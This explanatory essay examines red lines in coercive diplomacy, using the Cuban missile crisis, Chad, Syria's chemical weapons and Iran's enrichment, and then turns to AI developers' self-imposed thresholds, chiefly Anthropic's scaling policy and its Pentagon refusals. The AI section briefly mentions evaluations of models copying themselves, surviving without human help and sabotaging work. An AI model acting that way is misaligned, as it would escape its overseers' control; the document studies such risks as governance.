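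The method can show how a threat worked in one crisis, but not how often threats work that way. Cuba, Chad, Syria and Iran are well-known cases partly because somebody crossed a line or came close to it, and few people study a line that nobody approached. Even a random sample of four would be too small for a reliable estimate. If targets eventually violated half of all red lines, there would still be a one-in-sixteen chance that all four lines in the sample had been violated.

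### Cuba, 1962

On 4 September 1962 President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union not to put certain forces in Cuba, including organised combat troops and offensive ground-to-ground missiles. If it did, he said, "the gravest issues would arise". The trigger was fairly specific, but the response could have been anything from a protest to an invasion.

Kennedy's warning came too late, because Khrushchev had approved the missiles months earlier and they were already on their way. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later said he believed the president had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets wouldn't go. Sorensen suggested that if Washington had known the Soviets were sending 40 missiles, it might have drawn the line at 100.

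Washington was also slow to find out that the Soviets had crossed the line. According to George, Hall and Simons in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, officials decided on 10 September to avoid flying over western Cuba. They eventually set that decision aside, and a U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October.

Two days later, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said in September that the United States didn't care about missiles in Cuba. But he had said it wouldn't allow them, and he thought doing nothing now would increase the risks. This is unusually good evidence that a public threat raised *r*, the threatener's loss from backing down, because the remarks were taped before anyone knew how the crisis would end.

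Kennedy chose a naval blockade. *Towards 'world support' and 'the ultimate judgment of history'* (Colman, 2018) quotes his announcement of "a strict quarantine on all offensive military equipment" bound for Cuba. This line was clearer than the September one, and so was the response, since the navy would turn back any ship carrying such weapons. Khrushchev called the blockade piracy and told Kennedy that Soviet captains wouldn't obey it, but he had already ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn round. The Americans let a Soviet tanker through and boarded a Soviet-chartered Lebanese freighter, which carried no weapons.

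Altman used the Cuban missile crisis as one of two detailed cases in his 2015 thesis, along with the Berlin blockade of 1948–49. He argued that each side looked for ways to gain ground without openly firing on the other, and drew red lines to close off the other's options. The Soviets shipped the missiles in secret, which let them put them in place without attacking anyone. Kennedy's blockade then left Khrushchev to decide whether to shoot first.

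### Windows of credibility

In a later study, Altman used declassified documents to examine eleven red lines from the crisis and test two popular beliefs: that failing to punish a violation damages credibility, and that deterrence requires an unambiguous line.

He disputes the first belief, arguing that a violation opens a "window of credibility", a short period in which the violator fears retaliation. A threatener that acts quickly can offer not to retaliate in exchange for a concession, and so may gain something by giving up a response it didn't want to make.

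Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threatener would lose 6 units by responding and 4 by backing down, so it would rather not respond. The violator doesn't know this. Just after the violation, it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a response that would do it 10 units of harm. Its expected loss is 4, so it would give up anything worth less than 4 to be left alone. If a month passes without a response, it may put the chance at 5 per cent, and then it will give up no more than 0.5.

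Bargaining over the missiles in Cuba became possible on 22 October, when Kennedy revealed that he knew about them. Khrushchev feared an invasion, and by 25 October he was telling colleagues that he would remove the missiles if the Americans promised not to invade Cuba. Because Kennedy had started with a blockade, he could still use the threat of an attack to bargain.

Another violation followed on 27 October, when a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot, Rudolf Anderson. American officials had privately planned to bomb an anti-aircraft site if this happened, but Kennedy held off. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the president was under pressure to return fire, and that doing so could start a chain reaction. He also offered a promise not to invade Cuba and, secretly, the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev announced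 the next day that he would withdraw his missiles.

It is hard to tell how much the unpunished shooting contributed. Khrushchev had already decided to look for a deal when it happened. His son's account gives it more weight than Khrushchev's own memoirs do, and Altman accepts that American brinkmanship and the Jupiter offer also mattered. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes how historians went from seeing the crisis as an American victory to seeing a dangerous draw that owed something to last-minute compromise and luck.

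It is also unclear what punishment Khrushchev had reason to fear. Kim and Martín (2021) note in *At the Brink of Nuclear War* that, according to recent research, nuclear punishment is infeasible in most cases, partly because the opponent can strike back. If so, the believable danger was an air strike or invasion that might escalate out of control.

The window doesn't solve the original problem of preventing the violation. A violator that gains 5 by crossing the line and later gives up 4 to avoid punishment still gains 1 overall. And if a threatener always trades away its response for concessions, opponents will presumably learn to expect this and stop offering them. Altman presents the idea as an amendment to the view that threateners should punish violations, because the violator's fear soon fades.

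Sometimes a state crosses a red line and nothing happens. Despite Kennedy's warning against organised combat forces in Cuba, the Soviets had about 41,000 troops there, far more than the Americans realised. Most eventually left, but Altman attributes this more to Moscow's worsening relations with Fidel Castro than to American threats.

### A clear demand and a vague consequence

In response to the second belief, Altman argues that a threat can be ambiguous about its demand or its consequence, and that governments often do best to state the demand clearly and leave the consequence vague. A target can't stay behind a line if it doesn't know where the line is. But a government that hasn't named its response can choose one to suit the circumstances, which makes it less likely to fall into Sagan's commitment trap.

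NATO's founding treaty names a clear trigger, an armed attack on a member in Europe or North America, but each ally promises only "such action as it deems necessary". Kennedy's September 1962 statement on Cuba also drew a clear line but left the response vague, so he could choose a blockade six weeks later without seeming to do less than he had threatened.

This freedom probably makes threats somewhat less credible. In the British survey experiments, people thought Russia was more likely to use nuclear weapons when Putin explicitly threatened to. Altman's finding is partly about what governments choose to do, and they may value their freedom more than the extra deterrence. As Altman suggests, the nuclear danger in 1962 may also have made leaders vaguer than they would be in an ordinary dispute.

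His advice to make demands clear applies only to lines that aren't already obvious. For example, nobody had to tell the Soviets that bombing Florida would be a violation.

### Chad, 1983–84

France's red line in Chad was a line on the map, roughly the 15th parallel. In the summer of 1983, Libya was supporting rebels under a former president, Goukouni Oueddei, against the government of Hissène Habré. Libyan troops and aircraft helped the rebels capture Faya-Largeau, the main town in the north. France, the former colonial power, sent a force that grew to more than 3,000 troops in Operation Manta. The troops held positions along this line, and France promised to stop any advance south of it.

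The trigger was clear but arbitrary. No river or mountain range marks the 15th parallel, although a parallel is a conspicuous place to stop. The line was also hundreds of miles long, so small groups could slip through the desert between French positions. The French response was less clear. France would obviously fight a Libyan column heading for the capital, but it was much harder to say whether France would bomb Libyan bases in the north in response to a raid.

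Libya never sent its army against the French line in those two years. But in January 1984 rebels attacked Ziguey, a government post south of the line, killing about 30 soldiers and taking prisoners, including two Belgian aid workers. French aircraft pursued the rebels, who shot down a Jaguar jet and killed its pilot. France then moved the line about 100 kilometres north, to the 16th parallel.

This was a graded response to a clear violation. The rebels and their Libyan backers lost the use of a strip of desert, and France avoided a war with Libya. The response also shows the limits of a tripwire, since France chose a mild penalty even though a Frenchman had died. That fits Reiter's doubt that a few deaths can force a country to fight. But the rebels, not the Libyan army, had carried out the raid, which made restraint easier to justify.

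In *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, Slack (2018) argues that a small tripwire force can deter a conventional war if killing its soldiers would arouse nationalism at home and the defender can send more troops quickly. The attacker can still pursue the same territory by means that don't set off the tripwire.

Libya had plenty of such means on its own side of the line. It garrisoned the north and built a large air base at Ouadi Doum. France didn't try to drive Libya out, and it also kept Habré from marching north, which annoyed him. The line protected the capital and the south, where most Chadians lived, but for the time being it also gave Libya a safe hold on the rest of the country.

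In September 1984 France and Libya agreed to withdraw their troops from Chad. The French were gone by November, but many of the Libyans stayed. President Mitterrand met Muammar Gaddafi in Crete that month and afterwards had to admit that Libyan troops were still in Chad. In February 1986 the rebels and their Libyan allies attacked across the 16th parallel. Within a week French aircraft bombed the runway at Ouadi Doum, and France sent forces back to Chad. Habré's own army drove the Libyans out of most of the north in 1987.

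Slack chose Chad because the French presence varied so much in a few years. French troops were there from 1978 to 1980, left before Libya's victory in the civil war, and came back in 1983 and again in 1986. Comparing those periods is more informative than looking at Manta alone, and Libya made its boldest moves when the French were away. But France didn't come and go at random. Slack also selected his cases to develop the theory, so they can't provide an independent test of it.

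### Syria, 2012–18

President Obama's statement of 20 August 2012 was vague about both the trigger and the response. He said that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria's civil war would cross a red line and change his calculus. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais has advised against being vague about both, though he accepts that some ambiguity about one or the other can be useful.

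The phrase "a whole bunch" left room for small attacks. In June 2013 the White House concluded that President Bashar al-Assad's forces had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising the rebels more military support. Then, on 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area. The American government put the death toll at 1,429, although other estimates were much lower.

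Obama prepared to strike, but on 31 August he decided to ask Congress first. The British Parliament had just voted against taking part, and Congress seemed likely to refuse too. On 9 September, Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons, but added that Assad wasn't about to do it. Russia took up the idea the same day. By 14 September the Americans and Russians had agreed on a plan, and Syria was joining the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals over the following year.

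The National Interest's *Doing Red Lines Right*, written before the outcome was known, argues that the threat had failed whatever happened next, because a red line is supposed to prevent an act and Assad had gone ahead. Either he didn't expect a response or he thought the attack was worth it. The article recommends making responses closer to automatic, for instance by giving commanders authority in advance. It also argues that a president can't make a plausible threat if he needs a divided Congress's approval to carry it out.

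The other reading is that Obama made a good bargain in a bad situation. The planned strike would have left most of the arsenal in place, because it would have lasted only a few days and bombing stores of nerve agent is dangerous. The deal removed far more of the arsenal without a strike. This looks like one of Altman's windows of credibility, because the United States got something valuable in exchange for giving up a strike that Obama was reluctant to order. The threat can't have been wholly unbelievable in September 2013 if Assad and his Russian allies gave up so much to avoid it.

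These readings can both be true, because the first is about whether the threat deterred the attack and the second is about what the United States got afterwards. But the second assumes that fear of a strike produced the deal. Russia may have pressed Assad to accept it for reasons of its own, and Assad may have decided that he could win the war without most of his sarin.

American officials also disagreed about what a strike was for. According to Goldman's *Navigating Deterrence* (2015), General Martin Dempsey testified that his task was to change the regime's calculations about chemical weapons and reduce its ability to use them, while others also talked about upholding international norms. Goldman points out that these aims call for different targets. To deter Assad, planners should look for what he values most, which might include the Hezbollah fighters supporting him. To reduce his ability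 to use chemical weapons, they should hit the units and equipment involved. The threatened side will find it hard to estimate *h*, the harm from a response, if the threatener hasn't decided what to hit.

The bargain also let Syria keep its chlorine, which has ordinary industrial uses, even though the treaty bans it as a weapon. In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend counted 336 chemical attacks during the war, about nine in ten of them after Ghouta. Most involved chlorine, and few killed many people. International inspectors could never confirm that Syria had declared all of its stocks.

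In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base the attack had come from, and Syrian aircraft were using it again within days. A year later, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France fired about 100 missiles at three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme.

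The 2017 and 2018 strikes on Syria were limited penalties for particular offences, and the second was larger than the first. The 2017 strike didn't deter the attack on Douma. After 2018 there were far fewer reports of chemical attacks, but by then Assad's forces had retaken the suburbs of Damascus and had less reason to use gas. The strikes may have contributed to the decline, but the course of the war could explain it without them.

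### Ways round a nuclear red line

A government that wants to stop another from getting nuclear weapons has to choose which step to forbid. Altman and Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that a red line can have four weaknesses. It can be arbitrary, so that a step across it looks much like the step before. It can be imprecise or hard to verify. It can also be incomplete, leaving open another way to the same goal. Most possible nuclear red lines have at least one of these weaknesses.

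| Forbidden step | Some ways round it |
|---|---|
| A nuclear weapons programme | Do work that has civilian uses and dispute what it is for |
| A plant for making bomb material | Build a small one in secret, or use a different material |
| Enriching uranium above a set level | Stop just below the level and build up the stock |
| Assembling a weapon | Make the parts and keep them separate |
| Testing a weapon | Rely on a design without testing it |

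The first line is so imprecise that scholars disagree about past cases even decades later. One dataset counts Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan as having only explored nuclear weapons, while another counts all four as having pursued them.

A nuclear test is much easier to identify, but a state can have a bomb without testing one. Israel promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested to American officials that an unadvertised, untested weapon wouldn't count as introduced. India tested a device in 1974 but called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

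The most conspicuous lines come late. By the time a state tests a weapon, it may be too dangerous to punish. An earlier line leaves more time to act, but the work it forbids looks more like an ordinary energy programme.

Territorial salami tactics, in which one state repeatedly takes small pieces of another's territory, are rare in peacetime. Altman and Miller mention only a few cases since 1918. Nuclear programmes are easier to advance in small steps because enrichment naturally happens in stages. Altman and Miller also caution that a weakness in a red line doesn't by itself explain a violation, since the target might have crossed a better line too.

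### Iran, from 2012 to 2026

Iran was advancing in steps well before Israel drew its line. CNN's *Iran's Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts* (2026) records that Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium in November 2003. By July 2004 it had resumed making centrifuge parts but not enriching uranium. In August 2005 it restarted uranium conversion, the stage before enrichment. In 2010 it announced it would enrich to 20 per cent, which it said it needed for a research reactor.

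Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach about 90 per cent, the level weapons usually require. Natural uranium contains about 7 atoms of the useful isotope, uranium-235, in every 1,000. To reach 20 per cent, centrifuges have to remove about 965 of the other atoms, which leaves 35 in all. Removing another 27 brings the level to 90 per cent. (This ignores the uranium-235 lost along the way.) Going from 60 to 90 per cent means removing only about four atoms.

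In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He wanted to stop Iran before it had enough 20 per cent enriched uranium to make a bomb after further enrichment. Analysts took this to mean roughly 240 kilograms. Schelling thought lines based on quantities were hard to defend, but international inspectors could measure this one. Netanyahu implied that Israel would attack but didn't say so.

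The United States preferred a later line. Obama said he would prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and that all options were on the table. The Rising Powers Initiative summarises an argument by Jacques Hymans and Matthew Gratias that Obama's line was more defensible than Netanyahu's. They thought Iran was very unlikely to build an arsenal of untested bombs, so having enough uranium for a bomb wasn't the same as having one. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) argued that by singling out enrichment above 90 per cent, the administration gave the impression that it might tolerate work on designing a warhead.

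Iran stayed below Netanyahu's line. It kept producing 20 per cent uranium but turned part of it into reactor fuel, which would have been slower to use in a bomb. In November 2013 its unconverted stock was just under 200 kilograms. It also installed more centrifuges, including faster ones, so it could have reached the line more quickly. Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, had already observed that the regime "proceeded carefully" despite its bluster.

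The evidence that the line worked is much weaker than the evidence from Cuba, because it shows only that the stock levelled off where one would expect if Iran took the threat seriously. Iran was also under heavy sanctions, was negotiating with the United States, and had a research reactor to fuel, and any of these could have led it to limit the stock. Historians can read what Khrushchev told his colleagues in 1962, but nobody has comparable records of Iran's discussions in 2013.

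An interim agreement that November stopped enrichment to 20 per cent. The full agreement of 2015 limited Iran's uranium so tightly that its breakout time, the time needed to make enough material for one bomb, would have been about a year. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argued that early efforts had focused too much on finding the right red line. He thought policymakers liked tangible indicators and paid too little attention to what Iran wanted.

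After Trump abandoned the agreement in 2018, his administration began to treat any reduction in the one-year breakout time as unacceptable, according to Brewer and Nephew in *The new red line on Iran will fail*. Iran reduced it anyway, exceeding one limit after another from 2019 and reaching 60 per cent enrichment in 2021. By the end of that year, the breakout time was probably as little as a month, according to *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller, 2021). By late 2022, Iran had more than enough enriched uranium to cross the line Netanyahu had drawn ten years earlier.

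Nobody openly attacked the enrichment plants for about two and a half more years, though Iran blamed Israel for sabotage and assassinations. The United States and Israel kept changing what they said they wouldn't accept. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* warned that constantly shifting the lines damages the credibility of whoever sets them. Iran may well have learned that it could pass a line if it went slowly enough.

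Iran also did work that a red line on enrichment doesn't cover. According to *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), by JINSA, an American group that favours a hard line on Iran, officials disclosed in June 2024 that Iran was running computer models relevant to nuclear weapons. The United States reportedly sent Iran a private warning. Computer modelling is harder to verify than enrichment because inspectors can weigh uranium but can't easily see what runs on a computer.

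On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and on 22 June American bombers hit three of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, a figure India TV's *'May pursue 90% uranium enrichment if attacked'* still cited in 2026. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs. But Iran hadn't built up a stock at 90 per cent, and American intelligence had said in March that Iran wasn't building a weapon.

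The attacks therefore came long after Iran had passed the Israeli line of 2012 and before it had reached the American one. Opportunity probably explains the timing better than any red line does. In 2024 Israel had badly weakened both Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and Iran's air defences, which made an attack much less risky.

By February 2026 the United States was demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Hashem reported in *US sets zero-enrichment red line for Iran before Geneva talks* that Trump gave Iran 15 days from 19 February to reach a "meaningful deal". The demand was clear and had a deadline, but the threatened consequence was vague. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, two days after the date set for talks in Geneva and six days before the deadline. The opening strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel and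 American allies in the Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire began on 8 April.

Attacks like these may make later threats more believable but less effective. If Iran now expects another attack whether or not it stays below 90 per cent, it has less reason to stay below that level.

Iran has since made 90 per cent enrichment part of a threat of its own. In May 2026 Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for an Iranian parliamentary committee, said that it could be one response to another attack (Dincel, 2026, *Iran warns of 90% uranium enrichment in case of renewed US-Israeli attack*). The trigger is clear and the response is specific, but Rezaei said only that parliament would review the option. Carrying out the threat might also provoke a further attack on Iran.

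By the autumn of 2026, the United States and Iran had incompatible red lines. The United States wanted Iran to cut its enrichment capacity substantially, and a senior Iranian official answered that the right to enrich was a red line, according to a Reuters report carried in The Yeshiva World's *TEHRAN DRAWS RED LINE*. In JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile*, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi also refused to let Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium, which he put at 400 kilograms, leave the country. He thought the two sides could still find a formula for the stockpile, and said that Iran's nuclear doctrine hadn't changed "for now".

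## Red lines set by AI developers

Some AI companies have drawn red lines for themselves. Typically, a company promises that if a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the company will pause until it has adequate safeguards. Outsiders have the same reason to doubt this promise as they would a threat. Once a model has the dangerous capability, pausing will hurt the company (*c*) and so will breaking its word (*r*), and outsiders have to guess which will hurt more.

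### The pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back new ones, if they advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

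Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, a criterion that leaves a lot to judgment. It would also reach ASL-3 if it scored 50 per cent on a listed set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help, a far more precise criterion.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that danger from other companies' models wouldn't excuse the same danger in its own. But its policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally.

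Anthropic also chose the tests, judged the results and could change the policy, which it did several times. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the changes. In October 2024 the company turned the copying test into a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided they didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

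Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, for instance that the copying abilities it first worried about didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards. It may well have been right, since nobody had written such a policy before. But a company that wanted to escape an inconvenient promise could also make changes too small to attract much attention, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

Minor breaches had few consequences. Anthropic reported, in a review of its first year under the policy, that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

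### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) said it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

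The company had the same trouble with AI research. A model would cross one threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks before releasing version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

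With evidence like this, the right response depends on how much loss it would cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model would do 20 units of harm if the company did nothing. If a filter would prevent the harm but cause a loss of 1 unit, the company should use it whenever there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. If only a pause would prevent the harm, and it would cause a loss of 15 units, the company should pause only when the chance is above 75 per cent. At 40 per cent, the company should use a filter if it has one, but it shouldn't pause if it doesn't.

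Anthropic behaved roughly this way when it applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, while still unsure whether its models needed them. The safeguards had a reasonable cost, whereas a pause would have been much more expensive. If the harm is as large as 1,000 units, however, even a pause is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 1.5 per cent, which is why people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe have less patience with ambiguous tests.

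Two of Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had acted more slowly than it hoped and that the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company. It cited RAND's view that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible". It also worried that if a careful company paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

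Williams and Freund also write that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Suppose a company gains 1 from being honest about this. If it must then pause and lose 6, it will look for reasons to doubt the tests. If it only has to produce a report and loses 0.5, it may as well admit that the model crossed the threshold.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". Its own plans include keeping the ASL-3 protections. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the danger from Anthropic's models and explain whether the benefits justify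 it.

By Anthropic's own account, the roadmap has had some effect. One goal was for the company to find weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early.

Anthropic still has a duty to delay in some situations. Most of them involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

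| Situation | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
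| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless competitor has such a model or is close to one | None, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The policy doesn't list the last row separately, but it follows from the other rows. If competition is as fierce as Anthropic believes, the situation in that row may be the most likely one.

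The new policy also changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was well short of a threshold. Now it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about what its competitors are doing, and they have good reason to keep that secret.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it made the right decisions. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for it, or if the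 report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

Anthropic's definition of "highly capable" keeps changing. In February 2026 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI itself, not researchers' productivity. By July a model could qualify if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

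The other way to meet the July definition is for AI progress to be at least twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automation also has to be a plausible cause. In the policy's example, computing power and better algorithms together normally make AI training 9 times as effective in a year. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, making training 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

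Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It decided in July that steady progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If METR was comparing progress with and without AI, even a full doubling might not be enough under the July wording, though the finding sounds close to the threshold.

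The Financial Times reported the same month that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relays the report. If the report is right, the new policy includes triggers that can have consequences, but this is weak evidence.

### Was it a broken promise?

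The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made future commitments harder to trust. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. One employee, Evan Hubinger, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After the policy changed, Hubinger said he had meant that it made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

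Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts some of the blame on Anthropic's behalf. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself to pause. Before the revision, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* had already argued that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and that the way Anthropic presented it was misleading.

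Williams and Freund disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought Anthropic could otherwise have kept its pledge to pause and fallen behind, or kept it and eventually used its exception. That exception had become much broader in the second version of the policy, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They thought it was better to drop the pledge openly. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and if so, it gave up less than it seemed to. But they accept that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and that a report admitting to high risk won't get the same reaction.

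Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. So the critics and defenders disagree more about how much trust Anthropic should lose for making the policy than about whether it should have kept it.

A company that can rewrite its promise has a third option besides keeping or breaking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company would lose 6 by pausing, 10 by breaking the promise and 3 by rewriting it in advance. If the trigger occurs while the promise stands, the company will pause, since it would lose more by breaking the promise. If it sees a 30 per cent chance that the trigger will occur, keeping the promise carries an expected loss of 1.8, which is less than 3, so it leaves the promise alone. Once the chance rises above 50 per cent, the expected loss exceeds 3, so the company rewrites the promise when it becomes likely to matter.

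The timing fits, since Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". But a company that had honestly concluded its rule was bad would also want to change it before having to apply it. As thezvi says, changing the rule openly is better than quietly changing it just before a release.

Rewriting the policy does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much commercially. Its stock market debut in November 2026 broke records, according to The Straits Times. Investors may even have been relieved, since a pause could have lost them money.

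California's SB 53 adds only a modest penalty. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Anthropic says in its Transparency Hub that it meets this requirement with a separate document and that its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

### Two refusals to the Pentagon

On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to discuss two other red lines. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human involved. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to do either, but it wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

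Hegseth gave Anthropic until the evening of Friday 27 February to agree. If it didn't, the Pentagon would cancel the contract and declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic cooperate. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

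He refused on 26 February. He was willing to lose the contract but made no other threat, and he offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The government didn't carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which allowed all lawful uses but, according to OpenAI, respected similar limits.

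Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic had still kept both limits. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that later in 2026 Amodei included the clash in a list of costly decisions the company had made.

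### Why the refusals held

Anthropic maintained these refusals despite a direct threat from the government, but withdrew the pause pledge before anyone could test it. This might suggest that a yes-or-no refusal is more credible than a capability threshold. The refusal was certainly easier to observe, because finding out whether Anthropic had accepted the new terms by Friday evening required no laboratory trial.

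But some of this clarity came from the Pentagon's demand. People could argue about how much surveillance counts as "mass" surveillance, or how much human involvement stops a weapon from being fully autonomous. Nobody had to settle these questions because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop both limits altogether.

The cases differ in timing too. In his post on version 3.0, thezvi has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take a stand later. When Amodei refused, he knew what the Pentagon was threatening and could decide whether to accept the consequences. In 2023 Anthropic made a promise about models that didn't exist yet and competitors it couldn't predict.

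Refusing probably also risked less than a long pause would have. Anthropic could lose the contract and still build the next model, whereas a long pause might have made it fall behind the other leading companies. This is uncertain because the supply-chain designation could have driven away many other customers. Giving in would also have been humiliating, since everyone would have seen Anthropic drop its principles under threat, whereas it could revise its scaling policy without appearing to be forced.

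Competition alone can't explain the difference. Anthropic said it couldn't pause by itself because less careful companies would take the lead. It could have made much the same argument for accepting the Pentagon's terms, since another company was ready to take its place, but it refused them.

The two refusals may not be equally firm. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because current AI isn't reliable enough for them, and he offered to help make it more reliable. That limit could move as models improve, much like a capability threshold. His objection to mass surveillance doesn't depend on how well the model works, so Anthropic has less reason to reconsider it later. This is weak evidence about which kind of line lasts longer, though, because it comes from one company and a single confrontation.

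### OpenAI's Critical level

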